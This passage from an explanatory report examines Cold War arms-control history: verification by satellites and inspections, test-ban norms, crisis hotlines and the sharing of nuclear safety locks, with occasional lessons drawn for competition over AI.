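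By then the United States had already acted on the mistaken belief. After the Soviet launches of 1957, it started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The Bulletin article argues that this hastened a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The Americans might well have built ICBMs anyway, but they would have had less reason to rush.

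### Counting missiles from orbit

To disprove the missile gap, the Americans had to show that missiles were absent from a very large country. U-2 spy planes had photographed the main test ranges but not most of the places where the Soviets might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower had also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 over Sverdlovsk.

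Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite programme, succeeded in August 1960 after more than a dozen failed attempts. The first successful satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many suspected missile sites turned out not to be missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that spring that Khrushchev was bluffing.

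Satellites such as Corona are the best-known example of national technical means, a state's own instruments for watching others from outside. President Johnson said of them in 1967, "They let me know how many missiles the enemy has," according to a file kept by the NRO, the American spy satellite agency. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, whose text the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, each side promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately conceal things from them. Both governments had come to accept being watched so that each could check whether the other kept to the agreed limit.

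But seeing the Soviet force more clearly did not make the Americans cancel their own build-up. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, somewhat more than the new estimate. He still recommended that the United States have 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines by mid-1967. The copy in the National Security Archive's *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961) is dated 23 September, two days after the new estimate. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), McNamara gave the same totals for the force then in place.

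Carl Kaysen, a national security adviser at the White House, noticed that the number of missiles the Pentagon planned for depended little on the Soviet threat. His note of October 1963, published by the Office of the Historian, shows that the number of high-urgency Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750 between the 1961 and 1963 plans, while the planned number of American missiles only fell from 1,987 to 1,972. The Pentagon had changed its main justification each year. Kaysen suggested that McNamara might have settled on the smallest force the armed services would accept.

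Kaysen also objected to how the Pentagon combined worst cases. Its pessimistic scenario required six separate things to go badly, including Soviet missiles being more accurate and American ones less reliable. Even if each bad outcome was as likely as the expected one, the chance of all six was 1 in 64. But in his 1967 speech, McNamara defended planning for a "worst plausible case". When a government plans this way, learning that a rival is probably weak does little to reduce what it thinks it needs.

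Still, the satellites may have prevented a larger build-up. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minuteman missiles by 1967, and McNamara refused, mainly because the extra missiles would destroy few more targets. He was also confident of spotting a Soviet surge in time to respond, since a new Minuteman took about 26 months from order to deployment. Without that confidence, he would have had a stronger case for building the missiles in advance. Nobody can say how much it affected his decision, but it illustrates one way that seeing a rival's progress can allow restraint.

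The forecasts improved as well. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), from the Office of the Historian, put the Soviet force in October 1963 at 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers, within the range forecast two years earlier. But photographs of existing launchers could not show what Soviet leaders would decide next, and analysts who had once predicted far too many missiles went on to predict too few. According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American projections in the 1960s failed to recognize how much the Soviets would sacrifice to match or overtake the American missile force.

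### Soviet plans for the Moon

American intelligence did better with the Soviet lunar programme. The Space Review, an online magazine, reports that CIA analysts followed it almost from the start. They sometimes got technical details wrong, but they were surprisingly accurate about its schedule and its chances of beating the Americans. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the CIA regularly briefed NASA's head, James Webb, in 1968 about Soviet plans for a lunar mission by the end of that year.

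The threat that worried the Americans was real but less immediate than it looked. The Soviets were testing a spacecraft called Zond to carry cosmonauts around the Moon and back without landing, but the tests were going badly, and no cosmonaut ever flew in one. Zond 4 destroyed itself, Zond 5 came back on a dangerously steep path, and Zond 6 lost its air in November.

In December 1968, NASA sent three astronauts around the Moon on Apollo 8. Nobody had travelled beyond low Earth orbit before, and no crew had flown on the Saturn V rocket. Historians disagree about whether NASA took this risk because of the Soviets or because the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, was late.

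One explanation for NASA's decision to fly to the Moon without the lunar module is that the module wasn't ready. *Chariots for Apollo*, an official NASA history, recounts that inspectors had found many faults in it by July 1968. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, reasoned that the rocket and command module could go without it. Otherwise NASA would have had to test them in high Earth orbit or wait until 1969, with Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline approaching. Charles Murray and Catherine Bly Cox, in their history of Apollo, attribute the decision overwhelmingly to the schedule. The Space Review points out that their ten pages on the subject do not mention Soviet activities, and that no official NASA record shows Soviet plans playing a part.

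Frank Borman, the commander of Apollo 8, remembered it differently. He said his boss, Deke Slayton, told him in August that the CIA expected the Soviets to attempt a flight around the Moon before the end of the year, and that this was why the mission changed. In Audioboom's *Genesis*, a recording about his book, the historian Bob Zimmerman also presents the flight as a response to Zond. NASA's own account puts the lunar module first and adds the intelligence reports as a complication.

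The missing records are weak evidence, because officials had good reason not to write down what the CIA told them. Low had told an assistant to destroy one memo after it was read and keep no copy. Borman's account is also weaker evidence than it first appears. He was repeating what his boss, Slayton, had told him, and in PBS's version of that conversation, Slayton mentioned the late lunar module as well as the CIA. The lunar module's delay explains why Low made his proposal when he did. Soviet competition may better explain why others accepted such a bold plan so quickly.

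If competition did matter, accurate intelligence made NASA more willing to take a risk. That would fit the race models, in which learning that a rival is close behind can be more dangerous than not knowing. If competition did not matter, NASA's unusually good view of its rival had very little effect.

### Biological weapons after the 1972 ban

A satellite can photograph the launch pad that a missile needs. But a biological weapons plant looks much the same from above as a vaccine factory, because both need laboratories, fermenters and freezers.

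President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. In 1972 the American, Soviet and British governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The convention has no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

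The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which became the largest in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that officially made civilian medicines and came to employ tens of thousands of people. Together with military laboratories, it worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

A mistaken belief about the Americans seems to have been part of the motive. Many people in the programme thought the United States was ahead in genetics and that its renunciation was a trick. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled believing this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme there. Like Compton in 1942, the Soviets had assumed that a capable rival must be doing what they would do in its place. But their programme also had generals and institute directors with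 careers to protect, so better information alone probably would not have ended it.

Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it could not demand an inspection, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

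The United States did not restart its offensive programme during those years. Its ignorance may have helped to prevent a two-sided race, but it also left the Soviet programme free to grow, which risked more accidents like the one in Sverdlovsk. Earlier proof of the Soviet programme might have brought diplomatic pressure or persuaded the Americans to restart theirs.

The Americans already had suspicions but could not test them unless someone got inside the buildings. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites, starting with civilian ones. The arrangement broke down within a few years because they could not agree on access to military sites.

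## Have shared norms held competitors back?

The norms against nuclear tests and against weapons in orbit have mostly held, unlike the ban on biological weapons, although enforcement was weak for all three. Most breaches of these two norms would be easier to detect than breaches of the biological weapons ban, and states often gave up little by complying.

A norm can restrain a state even if nobody can punish the state for breaking it. Once there is a norm against nuclear testing, other governments can condemn a test as a breach without first having to argue about whether testing is wrong. If the condemnation does the state enough harm, it works like the fine in the example of the two firms.

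A norm also helps rivals who would both accept a limit but have to settle on the same one. It can give them a focal point, an outcome each expects the other to choose because it stands out. For example, a ban on all tests stands out more than a ban on tests above four kilotons.

### The moratorium of 1958

Public fear of fallout grew after March 1954, when radioactive ash from an American test in the Pacific fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, describes how this fear became a problem for the American government. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which made the United States look like the obstacle to a ban. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, wanted to keep testing. John Foster Dulles, the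 secretary of state, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Eisenhower complained that the commission's position offered nothing but an endless arms race.

The United States also seemed to have little to lose militarily by stopping its tests. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded that by the end of 1958 the country should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon. After an international conference of experts reported that monitors could detect most tests, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the other nuclear powers did too.

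The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all carried out last-minute nuclear tests in the autumn of 1958, before testing halted. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 77 US tests that year, up from 32 in 1957, and 34 Soviet tests, up from 16. The approaching halt probably brought some of these tests forward.

During the moratorium, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out no full-scale tests for almost three years. The Pentagon pressed throughout for permission to resume, so the moratorium did stop tests that powerful people wanted. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

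Khrushchev was under similar pressure from his own military, and on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. It set off 59 explosions by the end of the year. A series that large takes a long time to prepare, so the preparations almost certainly began while the moratorium was still in force. Everyone could see the first explosion, but the norm had not helped anyone detect the preparations.

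Kennedy responded with underground tests within weeks. He had pledged not to resume testing in the air, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and he held off until the following April. The norm still restrained him somewhat after his rival broke it, but not for long. In 1962 the nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, more than in any other year.

### A ban on the tests people could see

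Negotiators had been trying since 1958 to turn the moratorium into a permanent ban on all tests. They disagreed mainly about inspections. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies. He also did not want them to expose his boasts about missiles, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

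Inspections could have deterred cheating even if they were far from perfect. American officials long worked with a quota of 20 inspections a year, which they expected to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. If inspectors chose those tremors at random and always recognized a test, a single secret test would escape detection 80% of the time, but a series of ten would all go undetected only 11% of the time. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, was willing to accept an imperfect system for this reason, but conservative Republicans in the Senate were not.

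An American mistake made agreement harder. The Air Force office that tracked foreign tests greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and therefore the number of tremors inspectors would have to sort through. Soviet negotiators rightly disputed the figures, but the office's work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error.

The two sides also haggled over the number of inspections. The Soviets offered two or three a year, while the Americans came down from 20 to between eight and ten, and Kennedy would have considered five. No number stood out as an obvious one to settle on. A ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space required no inspections, so the two sides didn't have to agree on a number.

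In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev, who had rejected a partial ban for years, accepted one in July. Negotiators wrote the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days, and the American, Soviet and British governments signed it on 5 August. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

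The United States and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again, but they kept testing underground. The totals below, added up from the Arms Control Association's yearly counts, show little difference before and after the treaty.

| Years | American tests | Soviet tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–1958 | 151 | 75 | 226 |
| 1959–1960 (moratorium) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1963 | 153 | 138 | 291 |
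| 1964–1968 | 229 | 75 | 304 |
| 1969–1973 | 160 | 99 | 259 |

The two countries conducted 517 tests in the ten years up to 1963 and 563 in the next ten. This was partly deliberate. Kimball and Boese explain in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that Kennedy won the support of American military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The chiefs could have blocked the treaty in the Senate, so getting it ratified required a commitment to keep competing.

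The treaty may have slowed the Soviet side. Soviet tests fell from 213 in the earlier decade to 174 in the later one, while American tests rose from 304 to 389. The Soviets had to switch to underground testing, which was more expensive and which they had used for only two of their 138 tests in 1961 and 1962. But they may also have needed fewer tests after such a large series.

The gain for public health is much clearer. An American government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But the treaty removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban along with the fallout. Kimball and Boese describe this as an unexpected effect of its success.

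### The halt since the 1990s

The Soviet Union tried another unilateral halt to nuclear testing in August 1985. The Reagan administration wanted to develop new warheads and kept testing, with 14 explosions in 1986. The Soviets resumed in February 1987 and conducted 23 tests that year. The two governments later worked together to measure the size of each other's explosions, but both continued testing.

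The next attempt succeeded. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) gives much of the credit to protesters in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out about two thirds of its tests. They pressed Moscow to close the test site, and in October 1991 Moscow announced a one-year moratorium on testing. The US Congress responded with a US moratorium in 1992, over President George H. W. Bush's strong objections.

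The moratorium prevented a joint American and British test, called Icecap, that engineers in Nevada had almost finished preparing. This is unusually direct evidence of restraint, because the test was planned before the moratorium began. But interest in testing was already declining as the Cold War ended. The United States had gone from 15 tests in 1988 to six in 1992.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, however small, opened for signature in September 1996. France and China together conducted ten tests in 1995 and 1996, then stopped and signed. By then, the world's nuclear powers had carried out 2,046 tests. Ten more have followed: two each by India and Pakistan in 1998, counting each group of simultaneous explosions as one, and six by North Korea, the last in September 2017.

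The CTBT has never entered into force because it still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 countries it requires. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have only signed it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. The treaty's monitoring network of more than 300 stations is already running and detected all six North Korean tests, but nobody can order an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

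The norm has weakened since 2023. Russia withdrew its ratification that October, and said it was ready to test if the United States did. On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary suggested he meant experiments without a nuclear explosion, which the treaty allows. On 31 October, the United States cast the only vote against a UN committee's annual resolution supporting the ban, with 174 countries in favour and four abstaining.

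In February 2026, American officials accused Russia of very small secret tests and China of a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. They said China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. China called the claim a lie meant to excuse new American tests, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The monitoring network recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test. The network can confidently identify the cause of a tremor only above the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT, and these were far too weak.

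The treaty's limit is clear but hard to check. It forbids any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a test, but the monitoring network can reliably detect only explosions roughly a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb or larger. A government could secretly test below that size, or accuse another of doing so when nobody can disprove it. The Arms Control Association argues that the smallest tests would gain an experienced nuclear power little, because they could at most confirm weak designs that it has no plausible need for. The accusations may do more damage, because they give other governments an excuse to test.

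So far, no state has openly used that excuse. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reported on 9 October that the treaty had 188 signatories and that no state was openly violating it. The association campaigns for the treaty, but an openly declared test would be hard to miss. Trump and the Russian government have both presented any new tests of their own as a response to someone else's. Neither has claimed a right to go first, which suggests that the norm still affects who would get the blame.

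Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organization, warned in April that one country's test would lead others to follow (Lederer, 2026, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*). To improve its ability to recognize small nuclear tests, the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada on 30 September (NNSA, 2026). The American government is also pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). Depending on which sites they covered, such visits could help settle disputes that seismometers cannot.

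### Weapons in space

In October 1963, two months after the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the UN General Assembly called on all states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union had both said they did not intend to do so. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the promise binding and extended it to the Moon and the rest of space. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or missiles that pass through space on their way to a target.

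As far as anyone knows, no state has put a nuclear weapon into orbit. But a bomb in orbit was never an attractive weapon. It passes over its target only at certain times, and it is harder to maintain and control than a missile in a silo. The United States and the Soviet Union already had missiles that did the job better.

The Soviet Union did develop a weapon that came close to breaking the rule. Its rocket could put a warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, where the Americans had few warning radars. McNamara revealed the tests in November 1967 and said they did not break the treaty, because the weapon did not complete an orbit and the test flights probably carried no nuclear warheads.

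The treaty forbids placing such weapons "in orbit around the Earth" and does not mention a full orbit, so he could have argued the opposite. By choosing the lenient reading, he avoided declaring a breach in the treaty's first weeks in force. The Soviets deployed 18 of these missiles from 1969 and withdrew them by 1983, after the second strategic arms agreement had prohibited them. They had started developing the system in 1962, before the UN resolution, so the partial orbit is not good evidence that the norm held them back.

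The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is also hard to check. Other countries can see a satellite launch but cannot easily tell what the satellite carries. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. If Russia comes to want such a weapon, the norm will have to hold back a country that wants one, which it did not have to do during the Cold War.

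A breach of the newest space norm would be much easier to see, because destroying a satellite with a missile leaves debris that radars around the world can track for years. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, the United States did so in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in November 2021. The Russian test created more than 1,500 trackable pieces and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

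In April 2022, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired at satellites from the ground, sea or air. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine to call on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. These three were the only other countries that had conducted such a test. More than thirty countries later joined the American pledge, but most of them had no such missiles to test.

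The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and the pledge allows it to keep the missiles, improve them and test them without destroying anything. The pledge may still make the next destructive test more embarrassing for whoever conducts it, but there is no good evidence yet that it has stopped one.

### Did states give up anything they wanted?

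A sceptic could explain most of this record without norms, by arguing that states promised not to do things they had little wish to do. The Americans believed they were ahead when they stopped testing in 1958, and in 1963 they kept the right to test underground. Neither side needed bombs in orbit. Today, the United States has more test data than any other country, and the head of the NNSA told the Senate in 2025 that he would not advise testing. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) reports experts' view that new American tests would prompt other countries to test too and give them a chance to catch up.

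This explains a lot, but it assumes that restraint stays equally difficult over time. In 1999 the Senate rejected the CTBT by 51 votes to 48, partly because the programme for maintaining warheads without nuclear tests was still unproven. That programme has since worked better than its designers expected. The United States can now do without tests partly because it stopped testing and had to find other methods. Once a country has been forced to adapt, it may find it easy to live without something it was reluctant to give up.

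The halt in nuclear testing also limits weapons that nobody has built yet. A 2012 study by the American National Academy of Sciences concluded that even experienced nuclear powers would be unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of designs they had tested without several test explosions of more than a kiloton. Monitors would probably detect those explosions. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* similarly calls the ban a brake on technological competition, which limits on the number of weapons do not address.

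American officials reconsidered testing in May 2020, when one of them suggested that a quick test might put pressure on Russia and China in arms talks. The government did not go ahead. Its reasons are unclear, but the norm had at least made a test harder to justify than it would have been in 1970, when the United States tested 39 times.

Norms did not stop governments that badly wanted to do what the norms prohibited. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 even though it was certain to be condemned. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested after 1996, when they had much more to learn from a test than the older nuclear powers did. A norm seems to add a moderate penalty, which can be enough to deter a government when the benefit of breaking the norm is also moderate.

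The rules against atmospheric tests and against all but the smallest underground tests have held best. Both set a clear limit, outsiders could detect a breach with their own instruments, and the leading powers lost little by complying. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit held without reliable detection, but only while nobody had much use for the weapons. The ban on biological weapons also set a clear limit, but it failed where a government wanted the weapons and could hide them.

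In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, Eoin McNamara (2024) argues that norms could stigmatize unethical AI practices as they have stigmatized nuclear weapons. This is most plausible for practices that outsiders can recognize, such as releasing a model without publishing any safety tests. Stigma would do less to deter a dangerous training run that nobody outside the company knows about.

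## What did nuclear rivals tell each other, and what did they withhold?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other what they intended in a crisis, how a government could stop its own officers from using a nuclear weapon without permission, and eventually how many weapons they had. They did not tell each other how to build the weapons. What they shared depended largely on how much else a rival could work out from it.

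### Messages in a crisis

In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other mostly through their embassies. Staff had to encode, transmit, decode and translate each letter, and one of Khrushchev's took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles over Moscow radio, partly to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which opened at the end of August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave translators a text to work from and leaders time to think.

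The hotline between Washington and Moscow let the two governments exchange encrypted messages without having to show each other their secret encryption methods. Both used a commercial cipher machine made in Norway, and each supplied the key tapes for its own messages.

American and Soviet leaders first relied on the hotline between Washington and Moscow during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to help. Two days later, Kosygin threatened over the hotline to take military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer.

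The hotline made it less likely that a misunderstanding would start a war, but there is no sign that it slowed the arms race. The Soviet ICBM force grew from just over a hundred launchers in late 1963 to more than a thousand by the end of the decade.

### Design secrets

Days after the atomic bombings of Japan, the American government published an account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Officials wanted scientists to know what they could safely discuss, so the report explained the physics in general terms and left out most of the engineering. A Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies in Russian. A later American edition dropped a sentence hinting that the products of fission can choke a reactor. The Russian translators restored the sentence, so they had evidently compared the two editions, and the deletion had drawn their attention to it.

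From 1946 until Congress relaxed the rules in 1958, American law kept weapon designs even from Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. The Soviets got some design information from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave them the design of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb closely copied it. Historians often estimate that spying saved them a year or two. Neither government had any reason to share designs with the other, because a rival could use them to catch up and they could not be taken back.

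### A lock on the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps soldiers from arming it until a higher authority sends them the code. Early versions were mechanical combination locks. Later ones use an electronic switch that interrupts the arming circuit and can disable the weapon after several wrong codes. The lock protects against a thief or a rogue officer, but not against a reckless president. It also doesn't stop a bomb from exploding in a fire or a plane crash, which requires other safety features.

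The Americans developed these locks partly because they had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces. In 1960, visiting members of Congress found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft in Europe, guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons there.

Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviets to have coded locks on their nuclear weapons too, because a Soviet officer acting without orders could start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech in Michigan. Americans also discussed them with Soviet scientists at unofficial meetings. The Americans did not hand over hardware or circuit diagrams, but Soviet engineers were capable of designing a coded switch once they heard that one could control a warhead.

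The United States was later less willing to share PALs. Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in them in the 1990s, but the Americans declined. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered offering the locks to Pakistan but decided against it. They provided about $100 million worth of other help with nuclear security, including helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training. Pakistani officials also worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

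In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares these decisions and argues that a state's willingness to share a technique depends on how much sensitive detail it reveals. In 1962 the general idea was enough, and a speech could convey it. As locks became more sophisticated, engineers built them deeper into the warhead, so explaining how to install one meant explaining part of the warhead's design. Such techniques also depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by working alongside an expert. To pass it on, the two countries' scientists need long contact and enough trust for each side to believe the other is not there to spy.

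Other things changed between 1962 and 2001. The Soviet Union could do far more damage to the United States than Pakistan could, so the Americans had more to gain from Soviet locks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also forbade the United States to help Pakistan acquire nuclear weapons, and lawyers worried that a lock might count as help. The mixture of aid Pakistan received is better evidence for Ding's explanation, because relations between the two governments were the same for every item. The Americans supplied equipment that revealed nothing about warheads and held back equipment that did. But the legal objection also applied mainly to the locks, so this comparison does not completely separate the two explanations.

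The effect of the speech in Michigan is also uncertain. Soviet leaders already controlled their weapons tightly for political reasons, and might have developed locks anyway. Whoever inspired them, central controls proved useful when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, because Moscow still controlled the codes for the thousands of warheads left in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson for AI from permissive action links (PALs). It suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss risk management or incident reports, which nuclear plant operators already exchange. Discussing those subjects reveals less about how to build a capable system, but it may also do less to make one safe.

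### Does a safer weapon make a rival bolder?

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, sharing a safety technique can lead a cautious rival to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. Pakistan is a plausible example. It reportedly kept its warheads apart from its missiles for many years, which made theft or unauthorised use difficult but would also have slowed its response to an attack. With reliable locks on the warheads, its generals might have felt able to keep assembled weapons in the field.

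Suppose a lock makes unauthorised use of each deployed weapon ten times less likely. If a country has 100 unlocked weapons in the field and fits locks to them, it would have to deploy more than 1,000 in total before the risk exceeded its original level. If it has none in the field, deploying even one locked weapon adds to the risk. The objection that locks could encourage deployment is therefore much stronger for Pakistan than for the Soviet Union in 1962, which had already sent nuclear weapons as far as Cuba.

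The American record partly supports it. The locks helped answer Congress's complaints about weapons in Europe, and the number of American weapons there kept growing, peaking at about 7,300 in 1971. But the United States had been increasing that number before it had locks, and it had other reasons to continue.

A leader might also make threats more freely if no officer could act without permission. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe, while a leader can frighten a rival by creating a situation that might get out of hand. Locks make that second kind of threat less convincing, so safer weapons could lead to more brinkmanship or less.

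### Scientists in each other's laboratories

In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories visited their Russian counterparts in cities that had been closed to foreigners. Russian scientists were going unpaid, and both governments feared that someone would steal or sell nuclear material. The laboratories began joint experiments in basic physics, then worked together on fences, sensors and accounting systems for plutonium and uranium. Officials also approved exchanges on warhead safety that excluded design details. Much of this cooperation lasted until relations collapsed over Ukraine in 2014.

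The American laboratories started a similar but smaller exchange with China in the mid-1990s. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, had been among the visitors to Russia. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes the Chinese as latecomers to nuclear science, power and civil safety who were eager to learn. The two sides worked on ways to verify arms control agreements and keep track of nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated a protection system at an institute near Beijing.

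Fear of spying ended the exchange the following year. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of American warheads, which China denied. Los Alamos fired one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, who spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one charge of mishandling information. Prosecutors never showed that he had spied for China. In May 1999, the month the Cox report came out, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States called a mistake. After that, few American politicians wanted to defend visits between weapons laboratories, even though nobody had shown that secrets had leaked through the exchange.

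Russia already had advanced warheads, so an indiscreet American could have given away less of value there than in China. Russia also had far more poorly guarded material. This fits Ding's argument, but it means the Americans cooperated most easily with the rival that had the least to learn about design.

Cooperation between the United States and China recovered for a while, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, rivalry has since derailed official contacts. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026 for unofficial talks.

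### Telling a rival how many weapons there are

When the first talks on limiting long-range weapons began in 1969, Soviet negotiators would not say how many missiles their country had, so the Americans used their own estimates from satellites and other monitoring technology. One Soviet general privately asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet diplomats, who were not supposed to know about them. In the next round of talks, the Soviets agreed to supply figures, and their chief negotiator remarked that this undid 400 years of Russian history.

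New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, required much more openness. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, it allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and to have up to 800 launchers, including those not in use. The cap on launchers made it harder to keep spares for a sudden expansion. Each bomber counted as one warhead toward the warhead limit, even if it could carry many.

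The two governments told each other about their forces in several ways.

| Exchange | What each side learned | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Data, twice a year | Numbers, types and locations of missiles, launchers and bombers | 2023 |
| Notifications | When a missile or bomber moved or changed status | 2023 |
| Flight data | Measurements from some missile tests | 2023 |
| Inspections | Whether the declarations were true at the bases visited | 2020 |

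Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that both made that many until the pandemic. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, and the hosts covered what was inside its nose before opening it, so the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. If the hosts said a covered object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

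The satellites that had disproved the missile gap could count silos but not the warheads inside a closed missile. During inspections, the hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would pick, so a few visits could discourage cheating across a whole force. A joint commission also met to settle disputes about the rules.

The United States and Russia halted inspections under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine, and that future talks include the British and French arsenals. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded by withholding its own. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits and to keep giving notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

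Without inspectors, the Americans could still judge roughly whether Russia kept its promise. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department saw no large-scale breach. But in its 2024 report, the department said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of that year and might have exceeded it slightly at times.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, without verification. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi also discussed a six-month understanding. On 11 February, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

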